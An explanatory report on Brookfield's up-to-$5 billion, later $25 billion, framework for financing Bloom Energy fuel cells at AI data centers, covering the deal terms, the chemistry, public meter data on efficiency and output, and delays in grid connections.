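# Brookfield's Agreement to Spend up to $5 Billion on Bloom Energy Fuel Cells for AI Data Centers

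## What Brookfield and Bloom agreed

On October 13, 2025, the asset manager Brookfield and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy announced that Brookfield would invest up to $5 billion to deploy Bloom's fuel cells at artificial intelligence (AI) data centers, and Bloom's shares jumped. The joint release from Bloom Energy (2025) is dated October 13, though some accounts place the agreement in January 2026. On June 30, 2026, the companies raised the figure to $25 billion.

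A fuel cell turns fuel and air into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame. Bloom's fuel cells run mostly on natural gas and are usually installed on the grounds of the building they power. Under the agreement, Brookfield provides the capital for such installations, Bloom makes the fuel cells, and the data center typically pays for the electricity as it uses it.

Both announcements use some industry terms. Engineers measure power plants and data centers in megawatts (millions of watts) and gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, is electricity generated where it is used. A site is islanded when it runs without any connection to the public grid. On-site power can also be connected to the grid, and Bloom Energy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes systems tied to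 the local utility grid as historically the company's core offering. An AI factory is the companies' name for a large data center built to train and run AI models. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run cloud computing on the largest scale.

### The two companies

Brookfield Asset Management, based in New York, manages more than $1 trillion for clients that include pension plans, sovereign wealth funds, endowments, insurers and private investors. It favors physical assets and businesses that provide essential services. CoStar News' *Brookfield to invest $5 billion to deploy fuel cells at data centers* (2025) reports that it has more than 100 data centers, in countries that include Canada, Israel and Italy, under brands such as Compass, Data4 and Ascenty. Not long before the Bloom announcement, Brookfield had also invested in the utility Duke Energy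 Florida and agreed to supply Google with up to 3 gigawatts of hydroelectric power. So Brookfield has two reasons to be interested in fuel cells. Its own data centers need electricity, and it can earn a return by financing power equipment for other companies' data centers.

Bloom Energy, based in San Jose, California, is much smaller than Brookfield and still run by its founder, KR Sridhar. Its main product is the Energy Server, a packaged unit of about 325 kilowatts that uses solid oxide fuel cells. These cells are ceramic and work at high temperature. Bloom combines many Energy Servers into a power plant. It prints the cells in Fremont, California, and assembles the systems in Newark, Delaware. Bloom also makes an electrolyzer, which uses electricity to make hydrogen from water, but nearly all of its product revenue to date has come from the Energy Server.

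At the time of the October 2025 agreement, Bloom said it had deployed 1.5 gigawatts of fuel cells across more than 1,200 installations. The average installation was therefore little more than one megawatt, the scale of a hospital or a large store. But Bloom had already supplied hundreds of megawatts to data centers through the utility American Electric Power (AEP), the data center operator Equinix and the software company Oracle.

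Either the 1.5-gigawatt total that the companies published in October was already out of date, or it counts different things from Bloom Energy's later total. Bloom slides that give the company's market value as of December 4, 2025, list more than 2.05 gigawatts of deployments. Bloom's Fremont factory could then make about one gigawatt a year, so two months of production cannot explain the difference.

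Brookfield agreed to spend up to $5 billion, more than three times Bloom's 2024 revenue of $1.47 billion.

### The October 2025 agreement

The release contains four terms of substance, and all of them are looser than its headline suggests.

The central term of the agreement is that Brookfield will put "up to $5 billion" into deploying Bloom's fuel cells. The announcement uses "up to" before that sum only once, in the third paragraph. The headline and opening sentence give the figure as "$5 billion," as did much of the coverage. CoStar News, for instance, wrote that Brookfield had agreed to invest $5 billion. "Up to" makes the figure an upper limit, which is consistent with Brookfield spending all of the money or very little of it.

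According to Bloom's annual report, published the following year, the companies concluded the transaction in August 2025, two months before they announced it. Bloom describes it as a "prospective financing framework" of up to $5.0 billion over five years. Future Bloom projects are eligible if they meet certain investment and contractual criteria, which are not public, or if Brookfield approves them anyway. Brookfield therefore pays for fuel cells project by project, after a customer wants a power plant and the terms satisfy Brookfield.

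Bloom has signed this kind of contract before. In November 2024 it announced that AEP would buy up to one gigawatt of fuel cells, then the largest commercial purchase of fuel cells. The initial order was for 100 megawatts, a tenth of the maximum.

The second term made Bloom the "preferred onsite power provider" for Brookfield's AI factories around the world. The phrase appears only in the summary lines above the release, and the body does not define it. Ordinarily, a buyer considers a preferred supplier first and perhaps favors it in close decisions. Nothing in the release bars Brookfield from using gas turbines, engines or grid electricity at its AI factories. Sikander Rashid, who heads AI infrastructure at Brookfield, called the partnership "a powerful new tool," which sounds like one option among several.

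According to Bloom Energy, the framework gives Brookfield exclusivity over certain types of Bloom fuel cell projects and the right to review Bloom's project pipeline periodically. Bloom does not specify the types, but it presumably cannot take such projects to another financier, at least until Brookfield has passed on them. Neither right appears in the October release, so someone who read only the release would learn that Bloom had gained a favored position with Brookfield, but not that Bloom had given Brookfield one in return.

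Third, the companies said they were working together on the design and delivery of AI factories. Sridhar argued that power, building and computing equipment should fit together from the first day of planning. A plausible engineering reason is that Energy Servers produce direct current, and some new data center designs distribute direct current at 800 volts. A building planned around the fuel cells could therefore skip some of the conversions between alternating and direct current that an ordinary data center needs. But the release lists no tasks or budget for the joint design work, and it is hard to say what would count as failure.

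The companies also said that their joint projects included a site in Europe, which they would announce before the end of 2025. They did not name the country or customer, or give the site's size. The site does not appear in the June 2026 release.

#### Equipment, not shares

Brookfield's investment of up to $5 billion pays for installing Bloom's equipment. The money reaches Bloom as revenue when companies part-owned by Bloom and Brookfield buy Energy Servers. Neither release describes a purchase of Bloom shares.

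Bloom Energy reports a standstill arrangement that restricts Brookfield and certain of its affiliates from owning or trading Bloom shares. The company presents this as a consequence of the pipeline review. An investor who can see which projects Bloom is about to win has information the market lacks, and should not trade on it.

If Brookfield had spent $5 billion on Bloom's shares at their October 15, 2025 price of $117.53, it would have bought about 42.5 million, or roughly 15 percent of the number outstanding in early February 2026. That would have made it one of Bloom's largest owners. Another partner, the Korean company SK ecoplant, which distributes Bloom's products in South Korea, did own about 2.5 percent of the shares at the end of 2025. Bloom also agreed in October 2025 to grant Oracle, another partner, a warrant to buy up to 3.5 million shares at a fixed price.

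#### What the companies left out

The October release contains no price for the fuel cells or the electricity they make, no number of megawatts, no schedule beyond the promise about Europe, and no minimum that Brookfield must buy. It also does not break down the $5 billion into equity (the owners' own money) and debt. The split matters because a financier who borrows most of the cost can reach a large total with fairly little of its own capital.

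Later documents supplied some of these missing details. The annual report specified the five-year period. When Brookfield launched its AI infrastructure fund in November 2025, CommercialSearch's *Brookfield-Led JV Kicks Off $100B Global AI Program* reported that the framework covers up to one gigawatt of on-site power. Converge Digest gave the same figure and described the framework as the fund's first seed investment.

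Together, the two ceilings imply a cost of about $5 million per megawatt, or $5,000 per kilowatt. This is only a rough guide to what Bloom charges, because the companies may not reach both limits at the same time, and the $5 billion may have to cover construction and other equipment as well as the fuel cells. Bloom's description of the framework in its annual report does not include a minimum purchase either.

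### The June 2026 expansion

On June 30, 2026, less than nine months after the first announcement, Bloom Energy (2026) said Brookfield was raising its framework for financing AI infrastructure power projects from $5 billion to $25 billion.

"Framework to finance" is more careful wording than the October headline used. It matches the language in Bloom's annual report and makes clear that the money is for power projects. But elsewhere in the release, executives of both companies call the expansion a "commitment," and some of the press repeated the stronger word. ESG Today's *Brookfield Backs Bloom Energy with $25 Billion to Power AI Infrastructure* described Brookfield as "committing $25 billion." Power Magazine's *Brookfield, Bloom Energy Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership to $25 Billion* used the more accurate "project financing." The words "up to" no longer appear, though nothing in the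 release suggests that the figure now means something different.

Besides the sum, the most interesting change is whose data centers the money is for. The October text centered on Brookfield's own AI factories. The June text refers to power projects for AI infrastructure in general and attributes the expansion to demand from hyperscalers and AI infrastructure developers. Brookfield would therefore be financing Bloom's customers, as it had already begun to do, more than buying power for its own data centers.

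Sridhar had made a similar claim about demand in January 2026, in an interview for Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026), saying that Bloom had gone from no hyperscalers talking to it directly to "pretty much every hyperscaler." Those talks may not lead to orders, and Sridhar has an interest in sounding optimistic. In June, Bloom's chief commercial officer, Aman Joshi, cited the large deals that Bloom had recently announced, which are firmer evidence of demand.

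The June release also identifies islanded power as the product customers increasingly want. The October text did not use that term, but it described on-site power that could be installed without the existing grid.

Finally, the release places the enlarged framework inside Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund, which has a target of deploying $100 billion. Bloom's fuel cells could therefore take up to a quarter of the program. At its launch, the fund was seeking $10 billion in equity and had secured $5 billion. The rest of the $100 billion was to come from co-investors and what Brookfield's *$100 Billion Investment Program to be Deployed* calls "prudent financing." The $25 billion framework is two and a half times the equity the fund set out to raise, and the fund also has land, data centers and computing equipment to buy. To spend the full $25 billion, Brookfield will need a good deal of money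 from outside the fund, much of it probably borrowed.

The new text has no megawatt figure, no end date and no minimum. At the earlier ratio of $5 billion per gigawatt, $25 billion would pay for about five gigawatts, more than double the total deployed capacity given in Bloom's December 2025 slides.

### How much of the money has moved

Both headline figures, $5 billion and $25 billion, are ceilings on what Brookfield may end up paying. Neither release states how much of either sum it has bound itself to pay.

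Bloom Energy reports that in 2025 it earned $809.8 million from selling Energy Servers and other products to the ventures it owns with Brookfield, and another $52.3 million from installing them. The total of $862.1 million, which roughly indicates spending under the agreement, is about 17 percent of the original $5 billion ceiling and a little over 3 percent of the new one.

These figures are Bloom's revenues, which differ from Brookfield's spending. At the end of 2025, the ventures still owed Bloom $151.9 million. Bloom had also invested $36.5 million in them, so a small part of the money that paid for the equipment came from Bloom itself. Brookfield had therefore probably spent well below $862 million of its own cash on the fuel cells by then, and even less if the ventures borrowed.

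The number is still large enough to show that the first framework led to actual purchases. Spread evenly, $5 billion over five years is $1 billion a year. If the ventures began buying when the companies concluded the framework in August 2025, they used most of a year's share in about five months. At that pace they would have reached the original ceiling long before the five years ended, which is a fairly ordinary reason to raise it.

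The $25 billion is a limit, not necessarily a forecast, and the June release sets no period for it. If the original five years still apply, the ventures would have to buy about $5 billion of equipment and installation a year from 2026 until August 2030 to reach it. Bloom's total revenue in 2025 was $2.02 billion.

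## How the fuel cells turn gas into electricity, and how well they perform

Brookfield's money pays mainly for one product, the Energy Server. A data center that runs on Energy Servers buys natural gas rather than electricity, so its operator needs to know how much gas each unit uses, how much of its rated power it delivers and how long its cells last. Public meter readings show efficiency fairly close to Bloom's published figures, but output well below what Bloom has typically guaranteed. They do not establish how often Bloom has to replace cells.

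### Inside a cell

A solid oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic plate with an electrode on each side. Air flows past one electrode, the cathode, and fuel flows past the other, the anode. The ceramic plate, called the electrolyte, lets oxygen ions through but blocks electrons and gases. Bloom's electrolyte contains scandium oxide, a scarce material that helps the ions move.

Natural gas is mostly methane. Hot steam first splits the methane into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, a step that chemists call reforming:

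CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

Some other kinds of fuel cell need a separate reformer for this. Bloom Energy lists doing without one among the advantages of its design.

At the cathode, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes ions:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

The ions cross the electrolyte and react with the fuel at the anode, where they give up their electrons:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

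Some of the carbon monoxide instead reacts with steam to make more hydrogen, with the same end result. The electrons cannot pass through the ceramic, so they return to the cathode through an outside circuit as electric current. In *On-Site Power Using Solid Oxide Fuel Cells*, Razvan Panati, Bloom's vice president of product strategy, sums the fuel-side reactions as CH₄ + 4O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2H₂O + 8e⁻, so each methane molecule sends eight electrons around the circuit.

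Each carbon atom in the gas leaves the fuel cell as carbon dioxide, just as it would if the gas were burned, so a fuel cell lowers emissions only to the extent that it makes more electricity from the same gas. The carbon dioxide is more concentrated than in a gas turbine's exhaust because nitrogen from the air cannot cross the electrolyte and dilute the spent fuel. Panati puts its share of the fuel cell's exhaust at about 62 percent after water removal, against about 4 percent for a gas turbine. The higher concentration makes the carbon dioxide cheaper to capture, but in normal operation the Energy Server vents it into the air.

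### Voltage and heat

A cell's voltage measures how much energy each electron delivers. For hydrogen at 800 °C the theoretical value is about 0.98 volts under standard conditions. The Nernst equation corrects it for the actual mix of gases:

E = E° − (RT/2F) × ln[ p(H₂O) / (p(H₂) × √p(O₂)) ]

Here E° is the 0.98 volts, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, F is the charge on a mole of electrons, and each p is the pressure of one gas in atmospheres. The voltage drops as steam replaces hydrogen along the cell. Where 85 percent of the hydrogen has become steam and there is air on the other side, the limit is about 0.86 volts.

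A working cell gives less than that. The electrolyte and the metal connections resist the current, the electrode reactions use some of the voltage to run at a useful speed, and gas takes time to reach the surfaces where it reacts. All these losses tend to grow as the materials age.

The voltage largely determines the efficiency. Methane's energy, spread over its eight electrons, corresponds to about 1.04 volts, so:

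efficiency ≈ (cell voltage / 1.04) × share of the fuel that reacts × share of the power left after inverters and fans

Bloom's datasheet does not give a cell voltage, but the formula can be applied to typical values for the technology. At 0.80 volts, with 85 percent of the fuel reacting and 5 percent of the power going to inverters and fans, the efficiency is about 62 percent. At 0.70 volts, it is about 54 percent. Panati's slides give 60 percent for new Bloom cells and an average of 54 percent over their lives, a difference that may correspond to less than a tenth of a volt. A lower voltage at the same current also means less power, so output tends to fall along with efficiency.

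Bloom runs its cells at more than 800 °C, according to Bloom Energy's *2025 Impact Report*. The electrolyte conducts ions well only when it is very hot. Heat also speeds up the electrode reactions, so the cells can do without the platinum that low-temperature fuel cells need. It also drives the reforming step, which turns methane into hydrogen and carbon monoxide that together hold about a quarter more energy than the methane did. Most of that extra energy can come from heat that the cells would otherwise waste.

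The cells make steam as they run, and a system can feed that steam back into the reforming step. This fits Bloom's claim that the Energy Server uses no water in normal operation. It does use water at startup and when output falls below 20 percent of its rating.

Running so hot wears out the cells. Electrodes coarsen, seals and metal parts corrode, and every shutdown and restart makes the ceramics shrink and expand. Bloom can slow this wear with better materials, but it still has to replace cells during the life of a plant.

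### From a 65-kilowatt module to a power plant

One cell produces less than a volt, so Bloom stacks many cells in series and arranges the stacks in columns inside a power module of about 65 kilowatts. Five modules are enough for an Energy Server's rated 325 kilowatts. A drawing in a Bloom Energy brochure (2025) shows six module bays, which suggests some margin above the rating. Bloom Energy's current datasheet (2026) lists the unit at about 13 tonnes and nine meters long.

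Bloom groups ten Energy Servers into a 3.25-megawatt "stamp" and eight stamps into a power block. It describes the block as 25 megawatts, though the stamps add up to 26. A 100-megawatt plant needs at least 308 Energy Servers, and four power blocks contain 320. Bloom now ships the units on stackable skids, which it claims allow more than 100 megawatts to fit on an acre.

For a conventional data center, inverters turn the cells' direct current into alternating current at up to 480 volts, and transformers can raise the voltage to 34.5 kilovolts to carry power around a large site. Bloom's 325-kilowatt rating and published efficiency are based on the alternating current left after the unit powers its own equipment, so they already account for losses in the inverters.

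Technicians can replace a module while the rest of the system keeps running, and a customer can pay for spare capacity to cover failures. For systems installed after 2020 without spares, Bloom reports availability of about 99.9 percent, or nearly nine hours of downtime a year. With spares, the company expects close to 99.999 percent, or about five minutes of downtime.

The spare capacity a plant needs depends on the size of the units that might fail. For a 400-megawatt load, Panati's slides show 10 to 17 percent extra capacity for fuel cells, depending on the reliability target, and 38 to 43 percent for 25-megawatt turbines. Small units do have an advantage, because one failed fuel cell server takes out 325 kilowatts instead of 25 megawatts. But the comparison comes from Bloom, and a plant whose cells have aged below their rating would need more spare capacity than the slides show.

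### Following the load of AI computing

AI chips often work in step, so a large data center's demand can go from low to peak within milliseconds. An islanded plant, which runs disconnected from the public grid, has to handle that jump without the thousands of other machines that would help absorb it on the grid.

Fuel cells can change their current very quickly, but their fuel supply takes longer to adjust. If the current rises too high for the available fuel, oxygen ions can begin to react with the anode and damage it. Bloom therefore adds supercapacitors, which store a small amount of electricity and release it almost instantly. They handle sudden changes while the system adjusts the flow of gas. Bloom claims that its fuel cells respond at least twice as fast as turbines and engines, even without the supercapacitors.

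Panati's slides include a recording made with a customer's AI load profile, which alternated between 45 seconds at 90 percent of full load and 9 seconds at 10 percent, for an average of about 77 percent. If the cells of one Energy Server held steady at that average, the supercapacitors would have to absorb 217 kilowatts for nine seconds, or only about half a kilowatt-hour, and give it back during the next 45. Bloom rates the supercapacitors for more than a million cycles. A site that ran this way around the clock would reach a million in about 20 months, so it would matter a good deal how far past a million they can go.

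Bloom deployed load-following units at several sites in 2025. The public meters provide little evidence of how years of varying output affect the ceramic cells, because most of them are at stores, hospitals and utility sites with steadier demand.

### Gas and carbon dioxide from a 100-megawatt plant

The efficiency of gas equipment can be calculated from the fuel's higher heating value (HHV), which includes the heat held in the exhaust's water vapor, or its lower heating value (LHV), which leaves that heat out. Bloom uses LHV, which gives a higher figure for the same machine. For example, 54 percent LHV equals 48.8 percent HHV. The government data below use HHV.

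An efficiency benchmark of 46.9 percent HHV comes from Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, bets against Bloom's shares. In the July 2026 article *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*, Patel derived it from older Bloom documents that describe a typical guarantee of 52 percent LHV. A 2025 contract with Fresno County, California, has a higher guarantee, equivalent to 48.8 percent HHV.

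One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu). At 46.9 percent efficiency, making one takes 3,412 / 0.469, or 7,275 Btu of gas. A 100-megawatt plant at full power produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, which takes about 17,460 million Btu. At 1,032 Btu per cubic foot, the value New York's energy agency uses, that is 16.9 million cubic feet of gas a day.

Bloom's datasheet implies carbon dioxide emissions of about 117 pounds per million Btu of gas. The plant therefore emits about 850 pounds, or 386 kilograms, per megawatt-hour. The table repeats the calculation for other efficiencies. The lowest is that of a Bloom fleet in Delaware from mid-2015 to mid-2019, before Bloom replaced the fleet.

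| Case | Efficiency, LHV | Efficiency, HHV | Gas per day (million cubic feet) | CO₂ (kg per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cells, per Panati | 60% | 54.2% | 14.6 | 334 |
| Lifetime average, per Bloom | 54% | 48.8% | 16.3 | 371 |
| Guarantee cited by Hunterbrook | 52% | 46.9% | 16.9 | 386 |
| Delaware fleet, 2015–2019 | 48.7% | 44% | 18.0 | 411 |

Going from the guaranteed level to the Delaware level raises gas use by 1.1 million cubic feet a day, or nearly 7 percent. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per million Btu, the extra gas costs about $1.7 million a year, which is unwelcome but too little to justify closing a data center of this size.

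Panati's slides give a lower emissions figure, about 340 kilograms, but this is inconsistent with the 54 percent efficiency they also list. By the datasheet's ratio, 54 percent efficiency corresponds to 371 kilograms, and emissions of 340 kilograms would require an efficiency of about 59 percent, close to that of a new cell.

Even at 386 kilograms, the Energy Server emits less than the small combustion machines a data center might otherwise install. The same slides list about 515 kilograms for an open-cycle gas turbine and about 450 for a reciprocating engine.

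Fuel cells have less of an advantage over modern combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to run a steam turbine. The best of these plants convert a little over 60 percent of the gas's energy (LHV) into electricity. That corresponds to about 330 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or roughly 350 if the grid loses 5 percent on the way to the customer. New fuel cells match that, but average ones emit more. In its annual report, Bloom claims only "similar efficiencies" to combined-cycle plants after transmission losses. In a 2019 emissions note, Bloom put natural gas plants at 895 to 1,307 pounds (406 to 593 kilograms) per megawatt-hour, but that range leaves out the most efficient new ones.

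The US grid emitted an average of roughly 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 2023, counting nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants along with coal and gas. That is almost exactly Bloom's lifetime average, so a data center that switched from average grid power to Energy Servers would not noticeably change its emissions.

Bloom nevertheless claims a 25 percent reduction in the United States, because it compares its units with the plants that meet the last bit of demand, which mostly burn fossil fuel. This comparison is reasonable for a store that already has grid service, since turning on a fuel cell there lets some other plant run less. It is less convincing for a large off-grid data center. Bloom's analysis assumes that every project would otherwise use grid power, but the operator of such a site might have installed turbines, which would make Bloom look better, or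 might not have opened the data center for years, which would make it look much worse.

### Local air pollution

The case for fuel cells is much stronger on local air pollution. Nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, form when a hot flame causes nitrogen and oxygen in the air to react, and the Energy Server has no flame. Bloom's datasheet lists emissions per megawatt-hour of 0.003 pounds of nitrogen oxides, 0.013 pounds of carbon monoxide, and 0.01 pounds of volatile organic compounds. At that rate, a 100-megawatt plant running all year would emit about 1.2 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. Filters remove sulfur from the gas, so sulfur oxide emissions are negligible.

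Panati compares 0.22 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in Bloom's exhaust with 25 for a turbine and 90 for an engine. The comparison appears to leave out catalytic equipment, which can greatly reduce turbine and engine emissions at some cost. On the July earnings call, Sridhar called Bloom's air pollution "negligible" beside that of turbines and engines (StatementDog, *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). The datasheet supports this for nitrogen oxides, and California's air regulator has certified the current model. Bloom's low emissions also help with air permits.

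Bloom also estimates that its fuel cells saved $111 million to $152 million in US healthcare costs in 2025. That estimate uses the same assumption about displaced grid power as the carbon dioxide claim, so it is less reliable than the emission rates.

### What the public meters show

Hunterbrook gathered readings from public programs in New York, Delaware and California, from state-owned utilities in South Korea, and from federal filings. It compared them with three levels that Bloom has promised at various times: the 46.9 percent guarantee, a 45.2 percent floor below which the Fresno contract requires Bloom to repair or replace the system, and output of 95 percent of the rating.

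| Data | Coverage | Efficiency (HHV) | Output compared with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 37 systems, 2014–2025 | 52.0% when new; below 46.9% after a median of 20 months | About 90% in the first year, 80% by the last |
| Delaware | Fleet of about 30 MW, 2012–2025 | About 52% when new, 44% in 2015–2019; after replacement, 52% falling to 47% by 2023, then 49% | Average of 86%; below 95% in 152 of 156 months |
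| California | 234 projects, mostly 2012–2023 | Median of 55.6% in the first three months, 47.9% in year five | Median project 84% |
| South Korea | Four plants, readings up to mid-2026 | Two fell from 51% to 46%, one from 58% to 52% | 77% to 90% in the latest readings |
| US federal filings | 126 plants, 2011–2025 | 51% when new, 47% within two years | 110 of 111 reliably metered plants average below 95% |

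The meter data come from governments and utilities, which gives them more weight than a short seller's word alone. For two of the Korean plants, the utilities calculated the efficiency themselves. But Hunterbrook chose the benchmarks and interpreted the data. It also had to work out which of the federal plants were Bloom's, because the public records don't list the manufacturer. The datasets overlap, since some plants appear in both state and federal records.

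Bloom did not reply to Hunterbrook's requests for comment on the study. It had filed a rebuttal to an earlier Hunterbrook investigation, but the passage Patel quotes is about financial results and accounting. Bloom gave its most detailed answer to this kind of evidence in 2019, when the short seller Hindenburg Research used some of the same New York and California data. Bloom objected that New York's meters sometimes start as late as 538 days after a unit does, and so miss its best period. It also said that pressure boosters and backup batteries lower the readings at a few sites, and that the right measure is cumulative efficiency, which is all the electricity a system has made divided by all the gas it has used.

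Hunterbrook tested these objections by adjusting its New York figures in Bloom's favor. It allowed every system the full 538 days, added half a percentage point for metering losses and gave another three points to five sites that might have the extra equipment. Thirty of the 37 systems still fell below 46.9 percent within about four years. These adjustments address the late meters and the extra equipment, but not the objection about cumulative efficiency.

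#### Efficiency over a system's life

On the cumulative measure, 82 of the 126 federal plants pass the 46.9 percent line and 44 fail, a poor failure rate of about a third. Patel also reports that every New York system fell below the line, but that result isn't directly comparable because it measures efficiency at a particular time, after the cells had aged.

California's figures are quite favorable to Bloom. Median efficiency was 50.3 percent in the second year, 49.2 in the third, 48.5 in the fourth and 47.9 in the fifth. Even if the first year were no better than the second, the five-year average would be about 49.2 percent, or 54.5 percent LHV, slightly above Bloom's published lifetime average of 54 percent. Hunterbrook stresses that 105 of 231 California projects had at least one month below the replacement floor, but a typical project has about 60 monthly readings, so a single low month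 is weak evidence of poor performance.

Bloom's emissions inventory allows another rough check on efficiency. For 2025, Bloom reports 24,036 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 2.94 million tonnes of direct greenhouse gas emissions, the latter presumably nearly all from its fuel cells. At the datasheet's nitrogen oxide rate, the fleet would have generated about 8 million megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 367 kilograms of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, which again implies an efficiency of 54 to 55 percent LHV. This is only weak evidence, because Bloom's figures for avoided water withdrawal imply a larger output and an implausibly high efficiency, and the check is circular if Bloom calculated its emissions from assumed gas use.

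Most of the federal plants did somewhat worse than California's median. About 60 percent of the 126 never exceeded the guaranteed level by more than a point on the cumulative measure, which puts them below Bloom's published average. A cautious buyer might plan on 52 or 53 percent efficiency (LHV) instead of 54, and budget for 2 to 4 percent more gas.

#### Output

None of the 234 California projects averaged 95 percent of its rated output over the monitored period, and only two reached 90 percent. Equinix, the most relevant customer in the records because it runs data centers, received a median of 85 percent at its nine reliably metered sites.

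Bloom's availability of 99.9 percent is consistent with this, because availability usually describes whether equipment is able to run, not how much electricity it makes. A server with worn cells could run every hour of the year at 85 percent of its rating, so its availability would be high even though its output was low.

Low output can also have causes other than worn cells, such as a customer needing less power or a grid fault forcing a unit without backup equipment to stop. These could explain some weak months at a store. They are less plausible for Delaware, where the fleet supplies a utility and still averaged about 86 percent over 13 years.

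The shortfall means a data center needs more equipment. A 100-megawatt load needs 308 Energy Servers at full rating but 367 if each delivers 84 percent of its rating, which is 19 percent more before adding spares for breakdowns. An operator connected to the grid can buy the missing power, but one without a grid connection has to install the extra units or run fewer computers.

#### How long the cells last

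Bloom told investors in 2018 that it expected to average more than five years between cell replacements from 2017 onward. A year later it gave 4.8 to 5.2 years for cells shipped from 2016 to 2018. Hunterbrook argues that meter readings suggest an interval closer to two years.

That argument depends on treating the guarantee line as the end of a cell's life, but cumulative efficiency reaches that line much later than current efficiency does. Suppose a system starts at 52 percent and loses 2.4 points a year, the average decline in New York. Its current efficiency falls to 46.9 percent after about two years, but its cumulative efficiency takes about four years to reach that level and about five and a half to reach the 45.2 percent floor. By then the cells would be turning only 39 percent of the gas into electricity, but under a contract like Fresno's, Bloom would only just have become obliged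 to replace them. Cells can therefore decline rapidly and still go five years between replacements, with the added cost falling on whoever pays for the gas.

Patel replies that in several datasets the decline slows or reverses after the first year or two, as it would if Bloom were quietly replacing weak modules. A good lifetime average could then hide frequent replacements. Bloom may well be doing this at some sites, but fuel cells can also lose performance quickly at first and more slowly later, which would produce a similar curve. The California data do not identify individual replacements, and Patel acknowledges that the cause is hard to know. Bloom monitors each stack remotely and could resolve the question by publishing its replacement records.

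Bloom's impact reports have become less specific about how long its fuel cells last. According to Patel, the 2024 report predicted a median of five years before refurbishment. The 2025 report gives no number of years and states only that efficiency falls with age and that Bloom makes replacements. Panati's slides give an average life of more than five years for the latest generation of power modules, up from 1.9 years for the first. But Bloom began shipping the latest generation in 2024, so its figure must be a forecast.

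The replacement interval matters because Bloom's service agreements run 5 to 20 years, according to a company-supplied listing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Over 20 years, a system needs three replacement sets if its cells last five years and nine if they last two. Bloom bears much of that cost because it guarantees performance in return for a service fee.

Bloom has made modest payments when its systems missed their guarantees. Bloom Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $25.9 million for 2023, $21.2 million for 2024 and $18.0 million for 2025. The payments fell while the fleet grew, which is good evidence that most customers were getting roughly what their contracts promised, although these figures exclude the cost of the replacements that kept customers satisfied.

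The trend may have reversed in 2026. Patel reports payments of $8.4 million in the first quarter alone. He also reports that Bloom's current warranty liability rose from $20.0 million at the end of 2025 to $77.8 million at the end of June, and that Bloom linked higher guarantee costs to "the effects of fleet degradation" in its quarterly filing. OpenCapital's *Standard Product Warranty Accrual And Product Performance Liabilities, Net* lists the liability at $38.4 million at the end of March, up 91.7 percent in one quarter, which matches Patel's starting figure. Faster sales would also raise this liability, but they probably don't account for all of a nearly fourfold increase in six months.

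#### Old units and new ones

Much of the evidence concerns equipment that Bloom no longer sells. Of New York's 37 systems, 26 date from 2017 and 2018, and the state usually meters each for only about three years. California's records mostly end in 2023. The largest sites Bloom has disclosed are two 40-megawatt plants in South Korea, so its fuel cells have no long operating record at the scale of a large AI data center.

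The older units are still a useful guide to gas consumption. Bloom Energy's specification sheet for an earlier 200-kilowatt model lists the same efficiency range, 65 to 53 percent LHV, and the same carbon dioxide range as the 2026 datasheet. If newer generations are better, it should be mainly because their performance declines more slowly.

There is some evidence of that in Delaware. Patel writes that the cells installed there in 2019 declined at the same rate as the originals, but the study's numbers look more encouraging. The original fleet fell below the replacement threshold within a year of reaching full size. The 2019 cells took about four years to drop to the guaranteed level and later recovered to 49 percent. Maintenance may explain part of the difference.

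The more recent installations have had mixed results. South Korea's Yeongwol and Honam plants, built in 2021, lost about five points of efficiency in roughly three years, and their output fell to less than 80 percent of their rating. The two largest New York projects from 2020 also ran near 80 percent. The newest system in the New York data, a 2023 installation for Cablevision, has averaged about 94 percent of its rating over its life and was still producing 97 to 99 percent when the records ended in December 2025.

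## Why data centers generate power on site

Large new data centers often can't get a grid connection for years. An operator who could connect to the grid right away would have little reason to buy fuel cells, which cost more than turbines and lose output as they age. Bloom's main selling point is therefore time to power, or how long a new site waits for electricity. Michael Thomas, who runs the market intelligence firm Cleanview, told Axios that hyperscalers accept Bloom's relatively high cost because "all that matters is speed to power." Cleanview found early in 2026 that about a third of the new power capacity planned for data centers would bypass the grid entirely, up from almost none a year before. Many of those projects may never be built, but this is a very fast change for the power industry.

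### The wait for a grid connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a specific amount of power at a site, usually with a deposit and proof that it controls the land. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid to see which lines would overload, and whether voltages would hold if a line or power plant failed. A second study designs the necessary upgrades and estimates their cost. Once the developer signs an agreement and puts up money, the utility orders transformers and circuit breakers, obtains permits, and builds a substation and any new lines. If another large customer joins or drops out, the engineers may have to redo their studies.

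*Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a data center takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure to power it may take five to 15. The upper end probably applies to sites that need major new transmission lines. A site beside a substation with spare capacity can connect much sooner. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, should draw up to 1.2 gigawatts at a single location, as much as 313,000 typical American homes use at their peak.

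Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had 795 requests from large customers in its queue at the end of September 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Data centers accounted for 293 gigawatts of those requests, almost nine times the record 33.3 gigawatts that Oncor's system carried in August. Demand across the territory of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, peaked at 91.1 gigawatts.

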